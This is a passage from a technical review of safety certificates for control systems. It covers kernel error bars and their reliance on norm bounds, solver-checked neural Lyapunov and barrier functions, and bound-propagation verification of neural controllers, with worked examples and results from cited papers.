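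The condition cannot be met because B has its minimum inside the state space. Near the minimum there are states where B changes with x₁ but not with x₂, so the input has no effect on B. On one side of the minimum, B grows with x₁, so x₁ must fall in the model at a speed of at least 0.05 to allow for the error. On the other side, x₁ must rise at 0.05 or more. The model's velocity is continuous, so it cannot jump between the two. Therefore, no quadratic B with its minimum inside the state space can meet the condition with a fixed error bound on x₁. One remedy is to let B rise where it is well below zero, just as Robey and colleagues let their control barrier functions fall where they are positive.

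### What happens when the norm or the kernel is wrong

Many users set b to a constant such as 2 instead of deriving it from the theory. Fiedler and colleagues tested this practice on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller while the machine is running. SafeOpt tries only settings for which the lower end of the error bar on performance stays above a safety threshold. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with norm 10.

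| Choice of b | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Formula with a guessed norm, 2.5 | 1,338 |

With δ = 0.01, the theory allows about 100 unsafe runs. These experiments concern tuning, not barrier certificates, but a certificate built on the same error bar would have the same error.

Data cannot determine the norm of f. The minimum-norm function through noise-free measurements has norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y), so the norm of f is at least this large, but it could be much larger if f varies more between the measurements. Fiedler and colleagues review the known formulas for the norm and find none that gives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing a very large bound does not solve the problem, because the error bars become so wide that the algorithm stops exploring, and nobody knows how large the guess must be.

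The norm is also defined only relative to a kernel. For example, 0.5x + 0.25x² has norm 0.43 under the kernel (1 + xx′)² and infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel.

Choosing the wrong length-scale causes similar failures. In an earlier paper, *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) generated 50 functions and drew 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements from each. With the right kernel and norm, the bar contained the whole function every time, and b was only between 4.2 and 5. They then generated functions with length-scale 0.2 and fitted them with length-scale 0.5. The bar failed more often than δ permits for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001.

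The 2021 paper also contains a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. It held in every repetition, but the average width of the error bar was about 95, while a function of norm 2, like the one plotted in the paper, stays between −2 and 2.

If the assumed length-scale is too short by a factor of m and there are n state variables, Γ may have to grow by a factor of m^(n/2), because the norm of f depends on the length-scale. The same paper's claim that a length-scale that is too short does no harm and leaves the bound unchanged therefore needs correction. The factor is 1.6 in the paper's one-variable test, where the error bar was wide enough to absorb it, but it is 8 with six variables and an assumed length-scale half the true one.

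### Replies to the criticism

Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which settings look promising. It uses a Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the noise to decide which are safe. If a setting x gave the measurement y, any setting x′ with y − E − L|x − x′| above the threshold is safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can get L from physics or detailed simulations.

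Other papers try to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data and treats it as a local quantity, so the algorithm can explore faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) overestimates the norm with a scenario bound and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. It also argues that Lipschitz constants are about as hard to estimate as norms. For the squared-exponential kernel, however, a norm bound Γ implies the Lipschitz bound L = Γ/ℓ, but not the reverse. The scenario bound also replaces an assumption about the norm with one about the distribution of the samples.

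*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimisation to compute error bounds when the noise has a known limit. In its test on a grid of samples, doubling the assumed norm from 1,200 to 2,400 widened the average gap between the upper and lower bounds only from 20.3 to 24.4, while the corresponding Gaussian-process gap grew from 1,090 to 2,158. An engineer who can overstate the norm several times over without widening the bounds too much is much more likely to assume a large enough value, though the kernel still has to suit f.

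Some recent work evaluates error bars by how often they cover test data. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) reports the best combined score for coverage and width on five of six data sets. This is useful for prediction, but good coverage of test points does not show that the error bars hold at every state, which a barrier certificate requires.

### Unknown systems with random noise

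*Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers* (Schön, Zhong and Soudjani, 2026) addresses the three-room problem, where both the dynamics and the noise distribution are unknown. Salamati and colleagues estimated the expected value of B after one step using 400 runs from each sampled state. Schön and colleagues use one run per state, together with information from neighbouring states.

From N independent pairs (xᵢ, xᵢ⁺) of a state and its successor, they estimate the expected value of B after a step from x as

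Σ wᵢ(x) B(xᵢ⁺), with weights w(x) = (K + NλI)⁻¹k(x).

The largest weights usually go to samples that started near x.

The error bound uses a conditional mean embedding, which represents the distribution of the next state as an element of a kernel space. With a second kernel k₊ for next states, the embedding is m(x) = E[k₊(·, x⁺) | x]. If B lies in the space of k₊, its expected value after a step from x is the inner product ⟨B, m(x)⟩, so the same estimate of m can be used for every candidate B in that space.

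The ambiguity set contains every embedding within a radius r of the estimated one. Schön and colleagues assume that it includes the true embedding with a stated confidence. The inner-product argument used for f then shows that the estimated expected value is wrong by at most r·B̄·κ, where B̄ is an upper bound on the norm of B and κ = √k(x, x). The tightened condition is

Σ wᵢ(x) B(xᵢ⁺) + r·B̄·κ ≤ B(x) + c at every state x.

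The engineer designs B and can therefore bound its norm. The radius r now takes the place of the unknown constant.

To find B, they write it as a finite sum of sine and cosine waves. Such a sum can rise only slightly between the points of a fine lattice, and a known formula bounds the rise. In their two-variable example, with 520 points per axis and a highest frequency of 6, B can exceed its largest lattice value by at most 1.2% of its range on the lattice. The search becomes a linear program and needs no Lipschitz constant. However, they replace the estimated expected value with its low-frequency part and leave the size of the resulting error to future work.

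The two-variable example uses 1,000 samples and a horizon of five steps. The certified safety probability is 36.3% with 35 frequencies and 50.0% with 99. The true probability from one initial state, estimated by simulation, is 85–88%. Schön and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the barrier method itself, since the initial and unsafe sets lie close together.

These percentages come with no stated confidence because r = 0.001 is not derived from the data. Schön and colleagues explain that theoretical values of r are far too conservative in practice, so users often set r by hand. The value here looks too small, because even if all 1,000 samples had started from the same state, noise alone would typically put the estimated embedding at that state more than 0.001 from the true one.

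In the other example, a neural network with two layers of 200 neurons steers a car that overtakes another. With r = 0, the certificate gives a safety probability of 53.7%, which is valid only if the estimated embedding is exactly right. Raising r to 0.021 lowers this probability to 5.07%.

Even that low figure is doubtful. At r = 0.021 the allowance r·B̄·κ is 0.897, and a bound of 5.07% over five steps requires c to be at most 0.19. The estimated value of B must therefore fall by at least 0.7 at each step from every state. But at the state where B is lowest, its true expected value cannot fall if the car stays in the state space, as the theorem assumes. The estimate must be wrong by at least 0.7 there, which is most of the allowance, possibly because kernel estimates shrink towards zero where samples are sparse, so that B appears to fall when it does not.

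### Systems with hidden states

An engineer who cannot bound a norm can instead assume that the true system is drawn at random from a known prior distribution. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for systems whose full state cannot be measured. The dynamics are polynomials with unknown coefficients θ, and the data are noisy outputs from a single run.

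1. An algorithm proposes values for θ and the initial state, simulates the run, and compares the result with the recorded outputs. It accepts or rejects the proposal so that, in the long run, the accepted values follow the posterior distribution, which is the prior updated by the data.
2. Accepted values that follow each other closely are correlated, so the algorithm keeps only one in 151.
3. A sum-of-squares program searches for one barrier function that works for every system in a training set of these samples.
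4. The same kind of check tests the function on a fresh set of posterior samples.

Each sample here is a whole system, and the check covers all of that system's states. The scenario bound limits the probability that the barrier function fails for another system drawn from the posterior. If the prior is correct, the true system is also a draw from the posterior, so the bound applies to it.

The test case is a two-variable model of a nerve cell with three unknown coefficients. Only one of the variables is measured, 2,000 times. Lefringhausen and colleagues train on 696 posterior samples and test on 232, which gives a 95% probability of a valid certificate with 99.9% confidence. The barrier function is fixed before the test, so the (1 − ε)^N calculation applies, and 135 test samples would have been enough for the same guarantee. Drawing more samples from the posterior takes only computing time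 and requires no new measurements.

In 50 repetitions, 36 candidates passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system. This is encouraging, but the prior was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the true coefficients (0.01, −0.005 and 0) were well within one standard deviation of that mean. The experiment does not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

### Compared with scenario bounds

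Error bars for f restrict data collection less than scenario bounds do. In Fiedler and colleagues' 2021 theorem, each measured state may depend on all earlier measurements, as long as the noise is fresh each time. The engineer can therefore use one long run or measure wherever σ is largest. Scenario bounds need independent samples, as does the theory behind Schön and colleagues' embeddings. Schön and colleagues expect weaker conditions to suffice if dependent samples are counted as a smaller number of independent ones.

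The error bar also applies in regions that no run has visited, where a scenario bound limits only the total probability of a violation. Far from the data, however, the bar is usually too wide to support a certificate. With the squared-exponential kernel, σ is already back to 99% of its value without data at two length-scales from a single measurement, so the bar is roughly ±b.

In return, the engineer must supply a kernel, a norm bound and a noise level, or else a prior or a radius. A scenario bound for trajectories needs none of these. In the one-variable example with a spike between 0.799 and 0.801, if Γ is too small to allow the spike, the error bar excludes it and the certificate is wrong with no warning. A scenario bound would also miss the spike in most samples, but its ε would correctly account for it.

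Where their assumptions hold, these methods can need far less data. Jagtap and colleagues used 35 measurements of a jet engine, while Nejati and colleagues' method needed 257,149 pairs of states on a similar model. But the advantage shrinks as state variables are added, because every state has to be within about a length-scale of a measurement. If each variable ranges over ten length-scales, a grid with that spacing has about 100 points for two variables and a million for six. Standard Gaussian-process regression on N measurements also requires solving a system of N equations, which takes on the order of N³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million measurements.

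## Neural certificates that pass on samples and fail a solver's check

An engineer with a formula for the dynamics, from physics or from data, can give it to a solver together with a certificate. The solver searches the whole state space for a state where one of the certificate's inequalities fails. Such searches often find failures in certificates that passed at every sampled state.

### A learner and a verifier

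In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) gave an influential early version of this procedure for neural networks. In their system, the state's rate of change is a known function of the state and the control input. They learn a controller and a Lyapunov function V together in a two-part loop.

1. The learner starts from 500 or 1,000 random states. It adjusts the weights of V and of the controller to reduce the average of max{0, −V(x)} + max{0, V̇(x)} over these states, plus V(0)².
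2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, this counterexample joins the training data and the learner starts again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the loop ends.

A function can have zero loss and still violate the Lyapunov conditions, even at the sampled states. For example, the function that equals zero everywhere has zero loss, but a Lyapunov function must be positive away from the equilibrium. The verifier uses the strict conditions in its search, so it rejects this function.

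For an inverted pendulum, learning took 25.5 seconds and the solver 0.6 seconds. The resulting V satisfies the conditions within a distance of 6 of the upright position, except in a small ball around it. Chang and colleagues also ran the solver on polynomial Lyapunov functions from convex optimisation, and only the one for the pendulum passed. They note that such optimisation is numerically sensitive, so its results need checking too.

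*Fossil 2.0* (2023), by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, implements the same loop in a software tool. The tool trains neural candidates for many kinds of certificate, checks them with SMT solvers, and can design a controller at the same time. It consistently outperforms the first version of Fossil in the paper's benchmarks.

*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces the solver in the training loop with a gradient search, which moves from a starting state towards larger violations. This takes less computation, but the search can miss a counterexample, so finding none does not prove that the certificate is valid.

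### How a solver covers infinitely many states

Chang and colleagues use dReal, an SMT solver that works with boxes of states. For each box, it computes bounds on the expressions in the formula. If the bounds rule out a violation, it discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and checks each part.

In the one-variable example from the first section, V(x) = x² and

V(f(x)) − V(x) = x² [(0.5 + 0.25x)² − 1].

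For x between 0.1 and 1.9, the square bracket lies between −0.724 and −0.049, and x² is at least 0.01, so V drops by at least 0.00049 at every state in this box. The same calculation works for the box from −1.9 to −0.1, so two boxes are enough to prove that V decreases at every state at least 0.1 from the equilibrium. Because the Lipschitz argument did not use the formula for f, it needed 732 experiments on this system and had to let V rise by 0.01 per step.

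If the state space extends to 2.1, the bracket lies between 0 and 0.051 on the box from 2 to 2.1, so every state there is a counterexample. Random samples can miss this region, but the box calculation always finds it.

Close to x = 2 the bracket is almost zero, and the solver could go on splitting boxes forever. dReal avoids this with a numerical tolerance δ, which the user sets. It gives one of two answers:

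- **No solution.** No state in the region violates the inequalities, and the tolerance does not weaken this answer.
- **A solution within δ.** Some state satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula, so it may or may not be a real counterexample.

A false counterexample becomes an extra training point, which does not harm correctness, as the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains. But it can prolong the loop, because the solver may keep rejecting a valid certificate whose margin is smaller than δ. When the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, the solver Z3 can decide the formula exactly, so every counterexample is real.

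### Why the check leaves out a ball around the equilibrium

V changes very little near the equilibrium. In the one-variable example, V drops by only 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ in a step from x = 0.001. Chang and colleagues use a solver tolerance of δ = 0.01, so the solver could report states near the equilibrium as counterexamples for any V. They therefore exclude a ball around the equilibrium from the search.

By Chang and colleagues' formula, the final check excludes a ball of radius 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other systems. During training, the radius was 0.5. For a two-link robot, they report a valid V up to a distance of 0.5, so a ball of the training size would leave only its boundary to check. This makes the final check with the smaller ball essential. They describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, but the pendulum's ball includes angles of up to 0.2 radians, or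 about 11 degrees.

V always falls outside the ball, so a trajectory that starts in a level set inside the checked region must reach the ball. It may leave again, but V can't then rise above its largest value on the ball, so the check shows that trajectories end up in the smallest level set containing the ball. The check doesn't show whether they converge to the equilibrium, but an engineer can often determine this by analysing the linearised system.

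For two of the four systems, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the solver's answer applies to the relaxed conditions.

### Checks with binary variables

Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, study systems whose dynamics consist of linear pieces. These include systems with a ReLU network as controller. A ReLU neuron turns its input z into y = max{0, z}. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this equation is equivalent to

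y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − t), y ≤ ut, with t equal to 0 or 1.

Setting t = 1 forces y = z, and setting t = 0 forces y = 0. With these constraints for every neuron, a mixed-integer program can maximise V(f(x)) − V(x) over the region. If the maximum is negative, the certificate is valid in that region; otherwise, the state that attains the maximum is a counterexample.

Trying every combination of the binary variables would take too long, so the solver lets some of them take any value between 0 and 1, which can only raise the maximum. If the maximum is still negative, the solver can discard all the combinations this covers without checking each one. One controller in the paper has 40 neurons and so about a trillion combinations, but the complete search for a quadratic Lyapunov function took 13.7 seconds.

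The optimiser has numerical tolerances of 10⁻⁹, and Chen and colleagues accept a certificate only if the maximum is below −10⁻⁸. They also exclude a small region around the equilibrium, with a half-width of 0.0158 in the neural-controller example. The system is exactly linear in this region, so they can establish convergence there from the eigenvalues of a matrix.

Their certificates are quadratic functions of the state and, in some cases, of the next few states. The sampled inequalities are therefore linear in the unknown coefficients, so the learner can choose a candidate near the centre of the set of coefficients that satisfy them all. Choosing this way guarantees that the loop ends after finitely many rounds if the set of valid coefficients contains a small ball. Neural training has no such guarantee, because gradient descent can get stuck even when valid weights exist.

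A few sampled inequalities can also contradict each other, which proves that no certificate of the chosen form exists. This happened for two simpler forms, after four and seven rounds.

### Failures at the kinks of a network

Chang and colleagues use smooth tanh networks because a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, where two linear pieces meet. The kinks have zero volume, so it is tempting to ignore them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example that shows why this is unsafe. The system is

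ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where the controller may choose any input u. The barrier function h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is positive inside a diamond, and a network with four ReLU neurons represents it exactly. As in earlier sections, a control barrier function must not fall once it reaches zero.

At every state where h has a gradient, some input u keeps h from decreasing, because u changes x₁ and h depends on x₁. A test at random states therefore passes with probability one, no matter how many states it includes.

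At the upper corner (0, 1), however, x₂ rises at speed 5 whatever the controller does. Just to the right of the corner, u must be about −5 or lower to keep h from falling, and just to the left it must be about 5 or higher. Both inputs push the state towards the line x₁ = 0, where no input can keep h from falling. Zhang and colleagues show that every trajectory that starts in the diamond with x₂ above 1/5 leaves it. By symmetry, so does every trajectory that starts with x₂ below −1/5. Together these starting states fill 64% of the diamond, although the violation set has zero area.

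Zhang and colleagues find such failures by listing the linear pieces that touch the boundary h = 0, then checking each piece and every place where pieces meet. Their method checked a barrier with 64 neurons in two seconds, whereas dReal and Z3 had neither accepted nor rejected it after three hours.

If ten pieces share a point, there are up to 1,023 combinations of pieces to check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a system without a free input, checking each piece including its edges is enough. It also points out that the earlier method counts as a proof only if its nonlinear optimiser finds the global optimum every time. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the amount of checking by favouring networks with fewer pieces at the boundary during training.

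A counterexample can also come from the controller rather than the barrier. Zhang and colleagues trained a barrier function h for an aircraft that must avoid a tree, and dReal rejected it at one state near the boundary. With zero input, h would rise slightly there, but the nominal controller steered so that h fell at a rate of 1.30. The barrier function was valid, and a controller that enforced the barrier condition would have applied a different input.

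### How often certificates failed, and where

Chen and colleagues' experiments show this failure most clearly, because their learner's candidates satisfy every sampled inequality by construction. The five successful runs took 9, 11, 14, 16 and 20 rounds, so the solver rejected 65 of 70 candidates. Each run began without samples, so its first candidate was untested, but the other 60 rejected candidates had passed at every sample collected by then. The failure rate is high because each run collected only 8 to 19 samples, all counterexamples, but these were enough for the learner to find a valid certificate.

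In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang, Johnson and Lavaei start with many more samples. They train a network to satisfy the barrier conditions at random states and then check it with Z3 or dReal. In all three examples, the solver rejected the first candidate.

| System with two state variables | Initial samples | Where the first candidate failed | Candidate that passed |
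|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 100 | At (0, 1.875), near the upper edge of the state space | 7th |
| With exponential and trigonometric terms | 1,000 | In parts of the initial set and a corner of the unsafe set | 2nd |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | At about (0.481, −1.000), on the upper edge of the initial set | 8th |

For the pendulum, the text gives eight iterations, but a figure caption mentions only one retraining. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues also report that the first candidate was valid in several other simulations.

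Sparse sampling explains the failures in the initial and unsafe sets. The pendulum's initial set fills only 3% of the state space, so if the 1,000 samples were uniform, only about 31 of them fell in it. The condition on that set does not involve the dynamics, so the learner could have added thousands of points there without running the system.

Ren and colleagues checked 24 trained ReLU barriers for four systems, proving 17 valid and finding counterexamples for the other seven. This count does not separate barriers that had passed at every training sample from those that still had some training loss. In three of the four systems, the failures were among the larger networks. A larger network usually has more linear pieces, so it can fail in more places.

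The fully trained ReLU barriers in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments all passed verification, while two whose training was stopped early failed. A tanh barrier for a spacecraft also failed, even though it was fully trained.

### Counterexamples and scenario bounds

A scenario bound limits the violation probability to at most ε, so a counterexample does not contradict it. In the pendulum example, dReal located the counterexample to within a square of side 0.0002, which fills 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ of the state space. The violation set around it is probably larger, but a bound of ε = 1% would permit a much larger one. One per cent of the state space has an area of 0.16, almost a third of the area of the pendulum's initial set, so a certificate could fail on almost a third of the initial set and still satisfy the bound. For the diamond, the bound would hold with ε = 0.

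Retraining on counterexamples creates a different problem for the bound, which requires independent samples from a fixed distribution. The verifier selects each counterexample because the current certificate fails there, and the next certificate must then pass at that state. Passing there does not show how often the new certificate fails elsewhere.

The polynomial example shows the scale of the error. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues add 20 points within a distance of 0.1 of each counterexample. If an engineer added 1,000 such points around one counterexample to 1,000 random states and then used the scenario formula with N = 2,000, ε would roughly halve, although all the new points lie in 0.2% of the state space.

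One could count only the original random samples and treat the whole loop as the learning algorithm. The compression set would then have to reproduce every counterexample as well as the final weights, and its size would be hard to determine.

It is simpler to draw fresh samples after the last retraining and apply the (1 − ε)^N calculation to them. If the certificate fails and the engineer retrains it, the next test needs new samples.

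If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the violation set is empty for the model, and testing on fresh samples adds no information about the model. Fresh samples are useful when the solver times out, when a gradient search has replaced it, or when they come from the real system.

### Solver checks for unknown dynamics

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues obtain the formula for the next state from a single recorded trajectory. They assume the next state is A·D(x), where D(x) is a known list of terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients.

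The recorded states give a matrix D₀, whose columns are the values of the terms at each state, and a matrix X₁ of the states that followed. Without measurement noise, X₁ = A·D₀. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, there is a matrix Q with D₀Q = I, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

X₁Q = A·D₀Q = A.

The data determine the coefficients exactly if the trajectory has at least as many steps as there are terms. The solver then checks the certificate for the model with these coefficients. For the system with exponential and trigonometric terms, the list had six terms and the trajectory had length seven.

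The certificate B may rise temporarily. With r for the permitted rise per step, it must satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > (k − 1)r at every unsafe state,
- B rises by at most r in one step from any state where B ≤ (k − 1)r,
- B is no higher after k steps than before, from any state where B ≤ 0.

Along a trajectory, B starts at or below zero and is at or below zero again every k steps. In between, B can reach at most (k − 1)r, which is below its value at any unsafe state. The example with exponential terms uses k = 2 and r = 0.1. Its certificate fails the ordinary barrier condition, and dReal found a counterexample at the lower edge of the state space.

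The solver's answer holds only for the model, and the model is very sensitive to errors in the data. Over the seven recorded states, x₁ stays between 0.47 and 0.56, a range so narrow that the four terms that depend on x₁ are almost linearly dependent. In the worst case, an error of about one millionth in the recorded next states could change a coefficient by 0.1. This would move the predicted next state at x₁ = −2 by about 0.2, and the solver would check the certificate for the wrong system without any warning. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues assume noise-free data and say that existing results could extend the method to noisy data. A longer run that covers more of the state space would also make the coefficients more reliable.

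The list of terms must also be complete, as in Wooding and Lavaei's earlier method. Some related methods allow missing terms if the engineer knows a bound on their size.

The proof also assumes that the system stays in the state space, the square from −2 to 2 in both variables. But a trajectory that starts at (1.5, −1), a corner of the initial set, leaves the square at the eleventh step. The solver checked the conditions only inside the square, so the certificate can exclude unsafe states on this trajectory only until it leaves.

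The solver checks only the formula it receives, which may differ from the intended one. With the published coefficients, B is −0.013 at the state (0.2, −2) and 0.027 two steps later, which breaks the last of the four conditions. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals changes B by only about 0.01. The published certificate may contain a misprint, or the solver may have checked a different condition.

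Fresh runs of the real system can reveal errors in the terms, coefficients or formula if those errors cause unsafe behaviour. Applying the direct test from the second section to these runs bounds the probability of an unsafe run, even if the proof contains a mistake.

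## Neural Lyapunov functions verified by bound propagation

General-purpose solvers such as dReal slow down quickly as networks grow, as with the 64-neuron barrier in the previous section. Bound propagation instead uses a network's layered structure. It takes a region of states and computes guaranteed limits on each layer's output from the limits on the layer before. If the final limits satisfy the certificate's inequality, the inequality holds at every state in the region.

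### A network with two neurons

Let the system be f(x) = 0.5x and let V(x) = |x|. Two ReLU neurons represent V exactly:

V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

We want to prove that V never rises in a step from x to 0.5x, for x between −1 and 1. That is, the drop D(x) = V(x) − V(0.5x) must never be negative. The true drop is 0.5|x|, but a verifier has to bound it using only the network's weights.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both neurons in V(x) have inputs between −1 and 1, so each output is between 0 and 1 and their sum is between 0 and 2. In V(0.5x) the inputs are half as large, so the sum is between 0 and 1. The drop is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to show that V decreases. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest value of V(x) with the largest value of V(0.5x), although these occur at different states.

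Linear bounds keep track of x. For a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two endpoints of the graph. If z cannot change sign, the neuron is exactly linear and needs no approximation.

A lower bound on D needs lower lines for V(x) and upper lines for V(0.5x):

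- V(x) ≥ αx + α(−x) = 0,
- V(0.5x) ≤ 0.5(0.5x + 0.5) + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5.

The drop is therefore at least −0.5. This is better than −1 but still negative, so we split the region at 0. For x between 0 and 1, no neuron's input changes sign, so the linear bounds are exact and give D(x) = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. This is never negative, and the same argument applies to the other half.

| Region | Lower bound on D from intervals | Lower bound on D from lines |
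|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Interval arithmetic still fails after the split. On a piece from a to b, it gives the bound a − 0.5b, which is negative unless b ≤ 2a. Covering 0.001 to 1 would therefore take ten pieces on each side, and no finite number of pieces would reach 0.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same procedure for large networks. α,β-CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer with its bounding lines until only the state variables remain. It also has lines for sines, products and other operations, so it can bound a formula that contains the controller, the dynamics and V together. It splits any region whose bound is too low and processes tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the lines' adjustable slopes,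 which it can optimise.

The bounds also depend on where the verifier splits the region. Suppose the region in the example runs from −1 to 2. Repeated halving never cuts at 0, so one piece always contains 0 in its interior, and the bound on that piece is slightly negative however small the piece is.

### A quadrotor that has to find its own height

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) train a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function for a known discrete-time system. They use α,β-CROWN to verify controllers for systems with up to eight state variables. In some of these systems, the controller receives only sensor readings, and a third network, the observer, estimates the state from them. The estimation errors then count as additional state variables.

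Their formula for V makes it zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease needs checking. They choose a box of states, a level ρ and a rate κ > 0, and verify that every state x in the box satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ,
- the next state is in the box and has V at most (1 − κ)V(x).

Let S be the set of states in the box with V below ρ. A trajectory that starts in S stays in S, because its next state is always in the box and V keeps falling. Since V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − κ at every step, the trajectory converges to the equilibrium. S is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges. Checking that the next state is in the box closes a gap in some of the earlier certificates, which allowed trajectories to leave the region where the inequalities had been checked.

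Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then kept only the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step, on a square with side length 2 and V = |x|². The older method certifies the disc inside the square, with area 3.14, while the new one certifies the whole square, with area 4. For the quadrotors, the older condition was impossible to meet because a search always found states in the box where V rose.

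This search uses gradients, like the one in *Neural-NPV Control*. It starts from random states in the box and adds the states it finds to the training data. It takes little compute, so the verifier only has to run after training. The loss also rewards a large S and penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to make the networks less steep and easier to verify.

The cuts also have to pass through the equilibrium, for the reason given in the example, so Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour such cuts. The example code in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses κ = 0.1 and adds a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to the right-hand side, so the proof shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

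### Verified regions and times

Within months, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) improved on these results in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* by training networks to be easier to verify, as explained below. They estimated the volume of each verified region by counting grid points.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues: time | Volume | Shi and colleagues: time | Volume |
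|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 |
| Vehicle following a path, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 6.26 | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Hovering quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 3.29 | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The quadrotors move in a vertical plane. The one in the last row has to hold a constant height using only a laser sensor that measures distances to the ground. Four of its eight variables are estimation errors.

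Yang and colleagues call their region "decently large", although its volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ is about one part in 150,000 of the box they searched. Volumes shrink quickly in eight dimensions, so a box with this volume and the same proportions as the search box would have sides 23% as long. Similarly, the 164-fold increase in volume that Shi and colleagues report makes the region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

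The networks are also small. The quadrotor controllers have two hidden layers of eight neurons, and their V is quadratic. V is a neural network only for the pendulum and the vehicle, and only when the controller receives the full state.

Yang and colleagues also found an error in code published by Junlin Wu and colleagues (2023), who verified a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. The check should have skipped only a small cube around the equilibrium, where all six variables are below 0.1 in magnitude, but the code skipped every state where at least one of them was. In a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, this skipped 47% of the states instead of one in a million. With the error corrected, training no longer succeeded. Shi and colleagues later trained a controller for this system and verified it in 16 seconds.

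### Certificates that are true but hard to verify

When a search finds no violations, its certificate may well be valid, but the verifier can still take hours to prove it. The proof depends on the bounds, which depend on both V and how the network computes it.

In the two-neuron example, suppose training leaves two extra neurons in V, contributing 10·ReLU(x − 0.3) and −10·ReLU(x − 0.3). They cancel, so V is still |x| at every state and sampling cannot detect them. But the verifier bounds the two neurons separately, using a lower line for one and an upper line for the other. On the region from 0 to 1, the upper line for ReLU(x − 0.3) is 0.21 at x = 0.3, where the true value is 0. Multiplied by 10, this error makes the bound on the drop 2.1 too low at that state, where the true drop is only 0.15.

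The verifier now has to cut the region around 0.3 into pieces at most about 0.06 wide. A trained network can have many neurons that partly cancel, each with its kink in a different place. With several state variables, the kinks are surfaces, and the verifier may have to cover large parts of them with small boxes.

Training on samples does not favour removing the extra neurons, because the loss at every sample is the same with or without them. Yang and colleagues penalise large weights, but the penalty applies equally to all neurons, including those that cause no difficulty.

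Shi and colleagues include the bound in the loss. The lines are explicit functions of the weights, so the training algorithm can compute how each weight affects the bound. In the example, training reduces the factor 10 in both extra neurons, because this raises the bound without changing V.

Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the whole box into tens of thousands of smaller boxes, which serve as the training data.
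2. For each small box, compute an upper bound on the worst violation inside it and adjust the weights to push this bound below zero.
3. After each pass through the data, split the boxes whose bound is still positive. Cut each along the variable that reduces the loss most.
4. After training, give the final boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the remaining difficult ones further.

The loss also contains a small term for violations found by gradient search. Another term makes sure that enough random states have V below ρ, because otherwise the network could satisfy the condition by making S almost empty.

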